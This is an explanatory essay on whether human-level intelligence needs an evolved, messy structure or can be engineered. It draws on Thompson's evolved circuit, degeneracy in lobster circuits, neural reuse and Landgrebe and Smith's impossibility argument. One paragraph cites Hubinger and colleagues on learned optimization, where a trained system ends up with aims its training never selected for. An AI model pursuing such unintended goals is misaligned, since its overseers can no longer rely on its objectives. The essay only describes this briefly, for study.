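# Does human-level intelligence require evolved, messy processing, or can it be engineered?

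## What exactly is claimed about evolution and intelligence?

Humans are the one agreed example of human-level intelligence, and evolution produced them. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) gives the usual picture of the brain as an organ that took shape over hundreds of millions of years from parts that already existed in the ancient oceans. Computer scientists have tried since the 1950s to give machines the same abilities as humans. Some critics think this must fail because human-level intelligence depends on a tangled, many-layered adaptiveness that evolution gave brains and that no engineer can design. Their opponents reply that evolution is a slow search, that training a machine on data is a faster one, and that both can reach the same abilities.

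In this debate, *messy* means having overlapping, reused and irregular parts with no clear division of labour. A system is *engineered* if its makers chose its architecture, training method and data. By this definition, a modern chatbot is engineered, even though nobody wrote the steps it follows to answer a question.

### Evolution and training as searches

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out the standard conditions for natural selection in 1970, and Arthur (2026) starts from them in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*. Individuals in a population differ, some of the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in those respects. A population that meets these conditions changes over time, whether or not it is biological. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) applies the conditions to car designs: engines and bodies vary, manufacturers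 carry old blueprints forward, and reliable or economical models sell more.

The change can be slow. Suppose finches come with either short or long beaks, a share *p* of them have long ones, and long beaks give a small reproductive advantage *s*. Arthur uses the textbook equation for this case:

dp/dt = s·p·(1 − p)

The rate at which long beaks spread is close to zero when very few or nearly all of the birds have them, and highest when half do. In this example of one trait with two variants, long beaks with a 1% advantage need roughly 900 generations to go from 1% of the population to 99%.

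Selection is slow, but it is enormously faster than guessing. Arthur shows why with an example from Richard Dawkins, in which a combination lock has 23 wheels, each showing the letters A to Z, and the target phrase is METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL. There are 26²³ combinations, so someone who spins every wheel afresh once a second will need about 10²⁵ years to hit the phrase. If each wheel instead stays put once it shows the right letter, the expected time drops to about ten minutes, even if the wheels have to come right in one fixed order. If any order will do, Arthur's formula gives about a minute and a half. Arthur notes that real evolution has no target phrase. The lock only models how long it takes to reach something complicated when every improvement is kept. If correct letters are scrambled again too often, the search reverts to guesswork.

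The lock has no population and no offspring, only variation and retention. That makes it a useful bridge to the method behind nearly all current AI, which adjusts a single system over and over. Consider a program that tells photographs of dogs from photographs of cats. Its programmers do not write rules about ears and whiskers. They set up a neural network, which is a large formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and a loss function, which measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones. A computer then repeats one small step, called gradient descent:

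s → s − η∇L

Here *s* stands for all the adjustable numbers and *L* for the loss. The gradient ∇L is the direction in which a small change to the numbers raises the loss fastest, so subtracting it lowers the loss. The factor η keeps each step small.

Arthur counts gradient descent as cumulative selection because a loss is a fitness with the sign reversed and each step builds on the last. But the two processes produce variation differently. Mutations arise regardless of what the organism needs, so most are neutral or harmful, and selection then filters them. The gradient gives a useful direction of change for every parameter in the network at once. Arthur concedes that this variation is biased, while evolution's is random, but compares it to selective breeding and sees little harm in broadening the category to include it.

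If gradient descent counts as "something like evolution", then the claim that only something like evolution can produce human-level intelligence rules out nothing that AI companies are doing. People who make this claim usually have blind variation in mind. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) uses this narrower meaning, citing the psychologist Donald Campbell's theory of "blind variation and selective retention" and pointing out that the brain came about with no designer, no loss function and no gradient descent. From here on, "evolution or something like it" means blind variation and selection, which excludes gradient descent.

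Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, get most of their abilities from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Gradient descent adjusts the network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text, about 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3. Andrej Karpathy, who worked on early projects at OpenAI, calls pretraining "crappy evolution" in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He means it is the practical way to reach a starting point with a lot already built in.

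Evolution and gradient descent are both outer searches, meaning processes that look for a design. The brain or trained network they produce is the inner system. The distinction comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which uses it to explain how a system can end up with aims that its outer search never selected for. For example, evolution selects for passing on genes, yet some people decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues say they do not expect the comparison with evolution to hold up under intense scrutiny. One weakness is that a brain is shaped twice, by natural selection over generations and then by learning within a lifetime, whereas a network often starts from random numbers, as *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) points out. Pope,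 in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, adds that what animals learn during their lives is mostly lost when they die. So it is not obvious whether pretraining corresponds to evolution, to childhood, or to some of each.

### The argument and its four versions

Shadbolt (2022) argues in *From So Simple a Beginning* that evolution works over deep time and produces complex systems whose principles people struggle to decipher. On this view, anyone trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can handle widely differing tasks, faces difficulties on the scale of those in neuroscience. This is close to the common form of the sceptical argument. An article in *Skeptic* magazine made the engineering point more bluntly in 2006: "We don't know what to build, much less how to build it."

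Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. The only known human-level intelligence came from a very long evolutionary history.
2. Its workings are messy.
3. Nobody knows how to design such a thing.
4. So engineers will not produce human-level intelligence, or not without repeating what evolution did.

The premises describe the situation so far, while the conclusion is about what engineers could ever do. Shadbolt does not draw that conclusion. When he wrote, he expected no AGI any time soon, but he denies that there is any "in-principle embargo". Reaching the conclusion requires a stronger premise, and different people add different ones.

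- The process claim: only evolution, or a rerun of something like it, can find human-level intelligence.
- The structure claim: whatever process finds it, a human-level system must have the irregular, many-layered structure of an evolved brain.
- The design claim: people cannot write down a human-level system part by part, though an automated search might find one.
- The living-system claim: human-level intelligence needs an organism that maintains itself and has goals of its own.

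These claims are easy to confuse, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another. Suppose gradient descent produced a network as capable as a person, with insides as tangled as a brain's. The process claim would be false, but the structure claim could still be true. The reverse is also possible. Perhaps only a search as long and blind as evolution could find human-level intelligence, but what it found is a learning rule short enough to fit on a page.

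The dog-and-cat program shows why the design claim and the process claim are separate. Nobody has managed to write good rules for that job by hand, but gradient descent routinely produces programs that can do it. Old software shows that a system can be messy even when people designed it. People typed every line of a thirty-year-old payroll system, yet its parts overlap and depend on each other in ways its current owners cannot follow. The example is imperfect, because the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest argues that software itself evolves as communities use and modify it. Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021) report her view in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, their account of a workshop at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for complexity science.

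The living-system claim has little to do with ancestry. Shadbolt describes proposals for machines with something like homeostasis, the regulation of a body's internal state within the limits that keep it alive. Advocates of these proposals expect this to give the machines intrinsic goals. If machines of this kind reached human-level intelligence and no others could, the living-system claim would be true even though the machines had not evolved. Conversely, Risto Miikkulainen, another speaker at the Santa Fe workshop, evolves neural networks that control characters in video games. These networks have an evolutionary history of sorts but no body to keep alive.

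The one remaining dependence is that the process claim implies the design claim, though the reverse does not hold. If only evolution can find a human-level system, then people cannot write one down from scratch. The design claim is the easiest of the four to accept, because machine learning researchers already work on that assumption. Hubinger and colleagues describe them as specifying an objective and a learning algorithm and leaving the individual parameters to the search. A missing theory does not always stop engineers, either. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, told the Poggio Lab at MIT in an interview that people built steam engines before anyone had worked out statistical physics.

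### What "human-level" can mean

Most definitions of human-level intelligence are based on performance. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) ask whether a system matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They use a theory of mental abilities from psychometrics to divide cognition into ten equally weighted areas, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing. They deliberately exclude motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind, not its sensors or limbs. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) sets the threshold at roughly the median person alive today. Forecasters tend to define human-level intelligence by the jobs a machine can do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a definition common in expert surveys, under which a machine qualifies if it can do most human professions at least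 as well as a typical human.

None of these thresholds is precise. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" is a sociological comparison rather than a mathematical property, because people differ by culture, schooling and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks. That is fair, but a rough threshold is enough here, because the sceptics are not arguing about whether a machine would score at the fortieth percentile or the sixtieth.

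A second sense of intelligence concerns learning. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how well a system picks up new skills given what it already knew and how much experience it needed. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) contrasts his definition with those based only on performance. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) notes that a very large collection of narrow skills could come close to meeting a performance definition and still lack whatever the definition was supposed to capture.

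In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes and reject the objection that AI learns inefficiently. They write that a chess master who needed ten years to learn plays just as well as one who needed a single year. This is true of chess, but whether it is true of intelligence depends on how often a system has to deal with something it was never trained on.

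The third sense covers the whole organism. In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (2026), the linguist Rodriguez Louro and the biologist Rodger argue that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective, so comparing a language model with an isolated individual already leaves out most of that intelligence. Chen and colleagues call the demand for a body an anthropocentric bias. They argue that people would consider a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to them by radio, and that Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech.

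Which claim is in dispute depends largely on which sense of "human-level intelligence" is meant. If performance is the test, the living-system claim is a bold prediction that no machine without a life to maintain will ever do the tasks, and one such machine that did them would refute it. If the whole organism is the test, the same claim is close to true by definition, and it doesn't help an engineer predict what a machine will be able to do. If learning is the test, the process claim becomes more plausible, because people's quick learning may rest on biases that evolution took a very long time to build in. The structure claim is strongest if machines must resemble people in *how* they do things. Miikkulainen's game characters, for example, evolved to play well without much trouble, but human opponents found their play human-like only after he limited their accuracy and reaction time.

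The philosopher Tim Maudlin rejects the performance test for a different reason. In a comment under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, he points out that a big enough look-up table could give all the right answers without any intelligence. He argues that intelligence depends on whether a system produces its answers in something like the way people do. He would more readily attribute intelligence to a silicon-based alien than to a computer, because the alien would presumably have evolved. He treats evolution as evidence of intelligence rather than a requirement for it, so his claim about evolution is much weaker than the process claim.

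*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026) goes further and argues that the known mechanism of statistically optimizing token prediction already explains what language models do, so we don't need to appeal to intelligence. This seems to confuse the outer search with the inner system. Token prediction describes how the network came about but doesn't explain how it gets a particular sum right, just as natural selection doesn't explain how a brain does.

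### Who holds what

Few sceptics assert all four claims. Those from complexity science and cognitive science mostly stress what evolution contributed, without saying that machines can never have it. Millhouse and colleagues report general agreement at the Santa Fe workshop that evolution is the only process known to have led to robust general intelligence. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist there, warned against dismissing curiosity, imitation and other human motives as quirks that a general intelligence could do without, and the psychologist Alison Gopnik traced human learning to long childhoods and the care of grandparents. Forrest and Miikkulainen want to apply the lesson by evolving software. The living-system claim is strongest in theoretical biology, and *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* applies it to AI, calling for systems that maintain themselves.

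On the other side, Chen and colleagues, two of whom are philosophers, judge intelligence by behaviour and hold that it requires neither a body nor autonomy. Forecasters mostly define their target by tasks and jobs, without considering how the machine came about. Machine-learning researchers often accept much of what sceptics say about brains but deny that it matters. Karpathy, a typical example, is wary of comparisons with animals because animals come from a very different process, which he says he does not know how to run. He describes language models as "ghosts", imitations of what people have put on the internet, that can become somewhat more animal-like over time.

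## How does evolution make messy systems, and is the mess useful?

Under natural selection, every new variant is a modified version of its parents and has to survive and reproduce as it is, so a lineage can't lose the use of an organ for a thousand generations while a better one evolves. Dawkins's combination lock leaves out this constraint because turning one wheel never disturbs another. In an animal, one mutation often affects several organs, and old arrangements become hard to change once newer ones depend on them.

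In *Evolution and Tinkering* (1977), the French biologist François Jacob argued that natural selection works much more like a tinkerer than an engineer. An engineer has a plan, along with materials and tools made for the job, and a good one gets close to the best that the technology of the day allows. A tinkerer has no particular project and makes do with string, bits of wood and old cardboard. One of Jacob's examples was the lung. Some freshwater fish in stagnant pools with too little oxygen began swallowing air and absorbing oxygen through the wall of the oesophagus. A larger surface absorbed more, so selection favoured fish with pouches there, and over time the pouches became lungs.

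Genes have a similar history. Copying errors sometimes leave an animal with two copies of a gene when it needs only one. Mutations in the spare copy do little harm, so they accumulate, and occasionally the altered protein does something new. Duplication is a major source of new genes, but biologists have also found genes that arose from DNA with no earlier function, so Jacob went too far when he put the chance of a working protein arising from a random sequence at practically zero.

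Evolution can produce very tangled systems. Blood clotting, inflammation and part of the immune system each depend on a chain of about ten proteins, in which each protein cuts the next at a specific point. The fragments switch other steps on or off, and a fragment from one chain can act in another chain or do an unrelated job elsewhere in the body. An engineer who wanted three separate systems would be unlikely to connect them this way.

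Jacob's last example was the human brain. He described a new neocortex that evolution had added to an old emotional brain, like a jet engine on a horse cart. He took this picture from the neuroscientist Paul MacLean, and most neuroscientists have since abandoned it. The psychologist Gary Marcus argues more broadly in *Kluge* that the whole human mind is cobbled together. He told Marchant (2008), in *Why our brains are so clumsy*, that a kluge is a clumsy solution that gets the job done but may not be the best one possible. In The Kurzweil Library's extract from the interview, he adds that "fittest" only means the fittest of the available options. His evidence includes the unreliability of eyewitnesses and people's habit of putting more money into failing ventures.

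Jacob and Marcus explain why evolved systems are messy. If they are right, the mess is mainly a drawback of the way evolution works, and an engineer should be glad to avoid it. Anyone who thinks human-level intelligence depends on the mess also needs to argue that the mess is useful.

### Different parts that do the same job

One argument that the mess is useful starts from *degeneracy*, which in biology means the ability of structurally different parts to do the same job. The biologists Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally argued in 2001 that degeneracy occurs at every level of living things, from the genetic code upwards. Degeneracy differs from the redundancy engineers create by installing two identical parts. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, an article on the immune system, compares redundancy to a boat with twin engines and degeneracy to a boat with sails and oars.

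Suppose a boat has two engines. Each breaks down on one trip in a hundred, and bad fuel stops both on another one in a hundred. The boat is then stranded on slightly more than 1% of its trips, because the second engine can't help when the fuel is bad. If sails and oars each fail on one trip in a hundred for unrelated reasons, they fail together on one trip in ten thousand. Different parts tend to have different weaknesses, so they make better backups for each other.

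The best-known study of degeneracy in a nervous system concerns the lobster's stomach. A small cluster of nerve cells there produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire bursts in a fixed order. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, built a computer model of it with one neuron for each group and seven synapses, the connections through which neurons affect each other. They gave every synapse five or six possible strengths, starting from zero, and chose five or six versions of each neuron. Of these ten components, six had five settings and four had six. They simulated every combination:

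5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000 circuits

About 20% of the circuits (4,047,375) fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then compared 15 features of each rhythm, such as the length of the bursts and the gaps between them, with recordings from 99 real lobsters. They found that 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total, were within the lobsters' range on all 15. These successful circuits included all 150 possible combinations of neurons. Six of the seven synapses could take any strength in the range, from absent to extremely strong. The seventh, from the second group to the third, was at one of the three lowest of its six settings in 99.9% of the successful circuits, and it is weak in real lobsters too.

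The model leaves out two types of cell and merges others, but its main result seems to hold in living animals. *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, an overview of degeneracy in neuroscience, says recordings confirmed that animals with different circuits produce the same rhythm. There are limits to how much the circuits can vary, however. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* tested 100 different versions of a similar model and found that the rhythm survived changes to the synapses better than changes to the neurons' own electrical properties.

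Almost 98% of the original circuits failed the strict test, so the settings are far from arbitrary. A change in one setting often requires a matching change in another. Prinz and colleagues cite experiments in which neurons compensated for a change in one ion channel (a pore that lets charged particles through) by altering others. This helps a lobster, whose circuit has to keep working while its components change.

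This doesn't mean that an artificial system needs the same components. If hundreds of thousands of settings produce the same rhythm, nobody has to copy a particular lobster's settings to reproduce it. Degeneracy is therefore evidence that evolved systems are robust, but also that their exact details aren't essential.

### One part that does several jobs

Brains also show the reverse pattern. In *Neural reuse*, the cognitive scientist Michael Anderson (2010) argued that evolution and development often put an existing circuit to a new use while it keeps its old one. Broca's area, for example, is famous for its role in language, but it is also active when people prepare movements, recognize actions or imitate them. Anderson's view challenges neuroscientists' long-standing working assumption that each brain region specializes in one kind of task.

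Anderson made three predictions. A typical brain region should take part in many kinds of task. Older regions should have more uses, because they have been available for longer. Recently evolved abilities should draw on more widely scattered regions, because existing useful circuits are unlikely to be next to each other.

To test the first prediction, he reviewed 1,469 brain-scanning experiments covering eleven kinds of task, including vision, emotion, mathematics and reasoning. A typical region of the cortex was active in nine of the eleven. The experiments subtracted the activity in a control task, so the overlap is not simply due to every volunteer having to look at a screen and press a button. The results also supported the third prediction. Of all the abilities he tested, language used the most scattered regions and attention the least scattered.

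The evidence that older brain regions serve more kinds of task is weaker. Researchers don't agree on which regions are oldest, so Anderson assumed that the back of the brain is older than the front. As he predicted, regions farther forward tended to serve fewer kinds of task, but the correlation was −0.31, so position accounts for only about a tenth of the variation.

Anderson found the same pattern of overlap after dividing the cortex into nearly 1,000 small regions, but each region still contains millions of neurons, so two tasks can activate the same region while using different cells within it. He proposes that each local circuit performs a fixed low-level operation, and that different abilities combine these operations in different ways.

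If that is right, reuse looks less messy than it did at first. Programmers also write a routine once and call it from many places, and regard this as good design. *Reuse in the brain and elsewhere* (2010), a commentary, questions whether reuse is a fundamental principle of the brain. Reuse also occurs in chemistry, genetics, physics and linguistics, and the commentary suggests that the cases in the brain may be a fortunate convergence of separate phenomena. Either way, reuse can spare an animal from growing new tissue for every new ability. That is a good reason to expect it in brains, but it doesn't show that intelligence requires it.

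### Building with unreliable parts

The biologist Michael Levin argues that the kind of component evolution has to work with matters most. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, point out that the parts of an organism age, mutate, die and need replacing, and that the genome changes between generations. A body plan that worked only if every cell was the right size and in the right place would soon fail.

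Selection therefore favours parts that can reach the right result from different starting points. Levin calls this problem-solving, meaning reaching the same goal by different means, without implying that cells think. Parts with this ability can also cope with situations their ancestors never met. A mutation that moves an organ or changes the size of a cell is then less likely to be fatal, because the surrounding tissue adjusts.

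In cross-section, a newt's kidney tubule normally has eight to ten cells around a central channel. Biologists can produce newts whose cells carry extra copies of the genome, which makes the cells larger. These newts still grow to the normal size, but with fewer cells in each tubule. When the cells are extremely large, a single cell bends around itself to form the channel, producing the same tubule shape by a different mechanism.

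In another experiment, biologists grew tadpoles with eyes on their tails. The optic nerves from these eyes connected to the spinal cord instead of the brain. The tadpoles could still learn tasks that required sight, even though their ancestors had never been selected for seeing with their tails.

Pezzulo and Levin note that engineers usually take the opposite approach, making parts reliable, correcting errors as they occur, and separating a system into layers so that people can work on one layer without knowing the details of the one below. A programmer, for example, does not need to know which transistors are running the program. This makes systems easier to understand, but Pezzulo and Levin think that it also leaves them with passive components, and that much of the flexibility of living things comes from active ones. But active parts can also harm the organism. Pezzulo and Levin describe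 cancer as what happens when cells stop coordinating with the body and go back to surviving, moving and multiplying as single-celled organisms do.

The newt and tadpole experiments are good evidence that living tissue is flexible, but weaker evidence for Levin's explanation of how it became so, because neither compares lineages that evolved with reliable parts to lineages that evolved with unreliable ones. The experiments also don't show how much this kind of flexibility contributes to human reasoning. Levin's lab receives funding from a company that works on biologically inspired AI, as the paper discloses.

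Even if the explanation is correct, it doesn't rule out engineering. Pezzulo and Levin want engineers to build systems from active components without trying to copy every detail of biology. They also want these systems to maintain themselves and form their own goals, which is part of the living-system claim.

### Thompson's evolved circuit

All the examples so far come from animals, whose long evolutionary history nobody can rerun. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, evolved an electronic circuit on a real chip and then analyzed it to see how it worked. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the experiment in detail.

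The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of simple logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can rewrite. It had 64 × 64 cells, and Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson provided no outside components and no clock, which would have made the task easy. Many people thought the task was impossible. Each cell passes on a signal in less than five nanoseconds, while one cycle of even the faster tone lasts about 20,000 times as long.

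A string of 1,800 bits described each candidate circuit, which gives 2¹⁸⁰⁰, or about 10⁵⁴², possible configurations. Thompson started with 50 random strings. In each generation the computer loaded every string onto the chip, played five bursts of each tone, and measured the output voltage. The score was proportional to

|k₁V₁ − k₂V₁₀|

where V₁ and V₁₀ are the total outputs for the 1 kHz and 10 kHz bursts. He set the constants k₁ and k₂ so that a circuit that just copied its input to its output would score zero, because otherwise the population got stuck on such circuits. The computer kept the best string unchanged and bred the other 49 from the higher-ranking ones, mixing pairs of parents and flipping an average of 2.7 bits in each child.

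The best circuit in the first generation produced 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best circuit was mostly copying its input. By generation 1,400, its output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other. Thompson says that the waveforms at generation 2,550 would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". The behaviour looked right on an oscilloscope by generation 3,500, and the last stray spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100. He let the experiment run to generation 5,000, which took about 250,000 trials of five seconds each over two to three weeks.

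To find out which cells mattered, Thompson then held the outputs of as many cells constant as he could without harming performance. Only 32 of the 100 had to stay active. Some of these 32 had no wired path to the circuit's output. One cell's output was not connected to anything, yet holding it constant badly harmed the circuit's performance. Thompson suspected that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields.

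The circuit was compact because it used physical effects that designers deliberately suppress. Designing it on paper would have required equations for the electrical behaviour of every piece of metal and silicon involved. Designers avoid this by dividing a circuit into parts, restricting how the parts interact, and treating each transistor as a switch that is either on or off. These rules make a circuit understandable, but they exclude a huge number of circuits that would work. Thompson's selection process could produce such circuits because it scored only the output. Gradient descent is similarly unconstrained, because a loss usually measures only a network's outputs, and trained networks are also irregular inside.

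The same physical effects made the circuit fragile. It could measure time only through the behaviour of its components, which changes with temperature. It worked perfectly across a temperature range of about 10°C, which the population had experienced while evolving. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C, the output began to flicker. When he moved the population to another part of the same chip, the best circuit's score dropped by about 7%.

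Another member of the population already scored within 0.1% of perfect at the new location, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Thompson planned to evolve later circuits on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and voltages, so that only circuits that worked on all the chips and in all the conditions would score well. He expected this to solve the problem but could not be sure.

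This circuit strongly supports the design claim, since it is a small, working system that an automated search found and no engineer would have drawn. It gives much less support to the process claim, because the search succeeded only after Thompson designed a score that rewarded small improvements. Earlier attempts with a cruder score had failed. The circuit was also extremely efficient but not at all robust, two qualities that people often conflate when they praise evolved systems. It was not robust because selection made it reliable only under the conditions in which it had to perform.

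### Telling useful mess from residue

Some of the mess in evolved systems is probably left over from their history. Jacob compared the human eye with the octopus eye, which evolved separately and works in almost the same way. The light-detecting cells in a human retina point away from the light, while those of an octopus point towards it. In humans the nerve fibres therefore run across the front of the retina and leave through a hole, which creates a blind spot. Octopuses have no such hole, so a camera-like eye doesn't need one. The human arrangement may still be useful, because some biologists think it helps keep the light-detecting cells close to their blood supply.

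Memory is harder to judge. Marcus counts the unreliability of eyewitnesses as a sign of bad construction. Pezzulo and Levin see the same feature as useful, because people rebuild a memory each time they recall it, which lets them reinterpret old experience to suit a new situation. Both could be right, since a memory that stores the gist and reconstructs the rest may be good for planning but bad for eyewitness testimony. To settle whether the errors are necessary, someone would have to build a memory that generalizes as well as a person's without making them.

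The most direct way to test whether a part is useful is to remove it and see what happens. Thompson's experiment showed that 68 of his cells were unnecessary, but his automatic procedure missed some useful cells because their individual effects were too small to measure, although together they made a noticeable difference. Backups cause a similar problem. A sailboat's oars look useless until the wind drops, so a test under normal conditions will classify much useful degeneracy as junk.

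Comparing individuals and species gives a second kind of evidence. If a feature varies widely among healthy animals, its exact value can't matter much. If it hardly varies, as with the weak synapse in the lobster circuit, it may be essential, or the animals may all have inherited it from a common ancestor and never lost it. This is why comparing separate lineages, such as humans and octopuses, is so informative.

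The most relevant test for AI is to build a tidier system and compare it with the messy one, including when parts fail and when the task changes. If the tidy version does equally well, the mess was unnecessary, at least for that task. If it consistently does worse in the same way, the mess was probably useful. Failing to build a tidy version is weaker evidence that the mess is useful, because the engineers may not have found the right design.

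The range of designs in nature can't show whether human-level intelligence requires mess, because evolution has tried only some of the possibilities. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane, Levin and colleagues, 2026) maps cells, slime moulds, organs and artificial living systems by their complexity in space, computation and development. Large areas of the map are empty. Solé and colleagues argue that evolution uses a narrow set of workable designs, which depends on historical accident, energy requirements and ecological needs. They do not conclude that the missing systems are impossible. The map shows only relative positions, so the sizes of the gaps can't be measured from it, but the general point also applies to brains. Every known human-level intelligence has a messy brain, which we would expect if mess were necessary, but also if evolution simply had no other way to produce such intelligence.

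Some of the mess may be useful to a lineage without making any individual more intelligent. A species that can't change will eventually meet conditions it can't survive, so the lineages that last are those whose structure allows further change. The computer scientist Russ Abbott, in *Complex Systems + Systems Engineering = Complex Systems Engineering*, argues that evolution in the long run removes structures that hinder further evolution. Spare genes make further evolution easier, and so do tissues that adjust when a neighbouring part changes.

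Many engineered systems are under no such pressure, because their makers can discard a version and use what they learned to build the next one from scratch. A machine built this way doesn't need the features that helped an evolving lineage survive changes to its design. Engineers who have to keep extending an old system while people are using it work under something closer to evolution's constraints, and Abbott observes that their systems are often clumsy too.

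## Has anyone proved that human-level intelligence cannot be engineered?

If someone proved mathematically that human-level intelligence cannot be engineered, it would hardly matter which parts of the brain's messy processing are useful. Mathematicians have proved such limits before. In 1936, Alan Turing showed that no computer program can correctly determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. He derived a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists, so no later invention can get round his result. Two recent arguments are meant to establish a similar result for human-level AI. The entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue from the complexity of the brain, while a group led by the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij argues from the difficulty of learning.

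### Complex systems and the limits of mathematics

Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, hold that a machine equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. The book is now in its second edition, and its core argument has not changed:

1. Human intelligence is a capability of the brain and central nervous system, which form a complex dynamic system.
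2. Nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that lets it operate inside a computer.
3. The only way to build a machine with human-level intelligence is to run such a model.
4. So nobody can build one.

"Complex" has a technical meaning here, with two requirements. First, averages over time and space must lose information about the system. A thousand throws of a die last week are a good guide to a thousand throws next week, so a die is not complex. A friendship meets this requirement because what happens in it changes how it works afterwards. Second, the system's next step must depend on more than the last one or two. A chess player can choose a good move from the current board, with hardly any need to know how the pieces got there, but a remark between old friends may depend on something that happened twenty years ago.

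Landgrebe and Smith add that even an approximate model of a complex system is bound to fail, because its errors grow exponentially. Take a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. Suppose that any error in a computer model of it doubles every second:

error after t seconds = initial error × 2ᵗ

After 30 seconds the error is about a billion times larger, so an error of one nanometre in the starting position has grown to about a metre.

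The best-known reply is *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) by William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university. Working from the first edition, Rapaport points out that "cannot be modelled" could mean that no mathematics known today can model something, or that no mathematics ever could. Landgrebe and Smith intend the stronger meaning and give Turing's result as an example, but they offer no comparable proof. Rapaport collects passages in which they write only of "existing" mathematics, or of things that "we have no idea" how to do, and these support only the weaker meaning.

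Landgrebe and Smith cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who they believe ruled out the mathematical advance that human-level AI would need. In the University at Buffalo press release *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith said it would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus, and added, "We are not holding our breath." Rapaport answers that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either. He also rejects their comparison of human-level AI with a perpetual motion machine, because known physical laws forbid perpetual motion and nobody has found a law that forbids AI.

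All this leaves open the possibility of engineering human-level intelligence but doesn't show how to do it. Rapaport's objection to step 3 matters more. He distinguishes emulation, which reproduces the inner steps of a process, from simulation, which only has to produce the same results. Human abilities vary, so a machine would only have to fall somewhere within the human range, and it could do so without copying anyone's brain. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof. Human drivers aren't that reliable, and the sensible test is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than people do.

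Rapaport even thinks that imperfect models may be necessary, because anything that acts in the world would have too much detail to process if it didn't ignore most of it. He borrows an example from the physicist Frank Wilczek, in which a balloonist has no use for a description of every atom of gas in the balloon.

The exponential growth of errors is also a weaker objection than it looks, because it limits prediction of a *particular* system. A simulated double pendulum soon diverges from a real one started the same way, but it still swings like a double pendulum. An imperfect copy of a person's brain would soon have different thoughts from the original, and so would a perfect copy in slightly different surroundings. Neither copy would predict the person well, but that is no reason to expect either to be less intelligent.

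### Systems that nobody modelled

Step 3 fits projects in which scientists write equations for the brain and run them on a computer. The makers of language models instead choose a network, a loss function and a body of text, and gradient descent sets the network's weights. Thompson's tone detector is a small counterexample to the idea that people need a model of how a device works in order to build it. Rapaport makes the same point about computers, which people build even though Landgrebe and Smith count them among the systems that mathematics cannot fully analyse.

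The book therefore makes a good case against working out a mind part by part, which supports the design claim. Extending the argument to trained systems requires a further premise, which Landgrebe and Smith supply. A trained network is a mathematical model fitted to examples, and for language, they argue, "there is no distribution from which one could sample adequate training material". Their reason is that speakers act on their intentions of the moment and on a shared history, so past conversations are a poor sample of future ones. In the first edition, they judged it impossible even to begin collecting enough data to train a network whose replies would suit any conversation as a whole. In the second edition, they apply the argument to ChatGPT and other large language models.

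This is a forecast about how far learning carries over to new cases, and the evidence so far is against it. As early as 2023, Rapaport conceded that ChatGPT arguably produced replies that suited a whole conversation, although he thought that it understood nothing and that human-level AI would also need other methods. Dependence on the distant past does not rule out a statistical model either, since a language model takes thousands of earlier words into account when it predicts the next one.

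Children are also a problem for the premise that no sample of conversation could be adequate for learning to talk. They learn from a limited sample of other people's conversations, which come from the same shifting, history-dependent process. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that children bring something to the task that a network lacks. That may well be true, but it is a claim about what learners start with, which the mathematics of complex systems doesn't establish.

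### Learning as an intractable problem

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, make their claim about learning from the start, and they state it as a theorem. They also grant that human thought is a form of computation, so they accept that a machine could think like a person in principle. What they deny is that anyone can find such a machine with a realistic amount of time and data.

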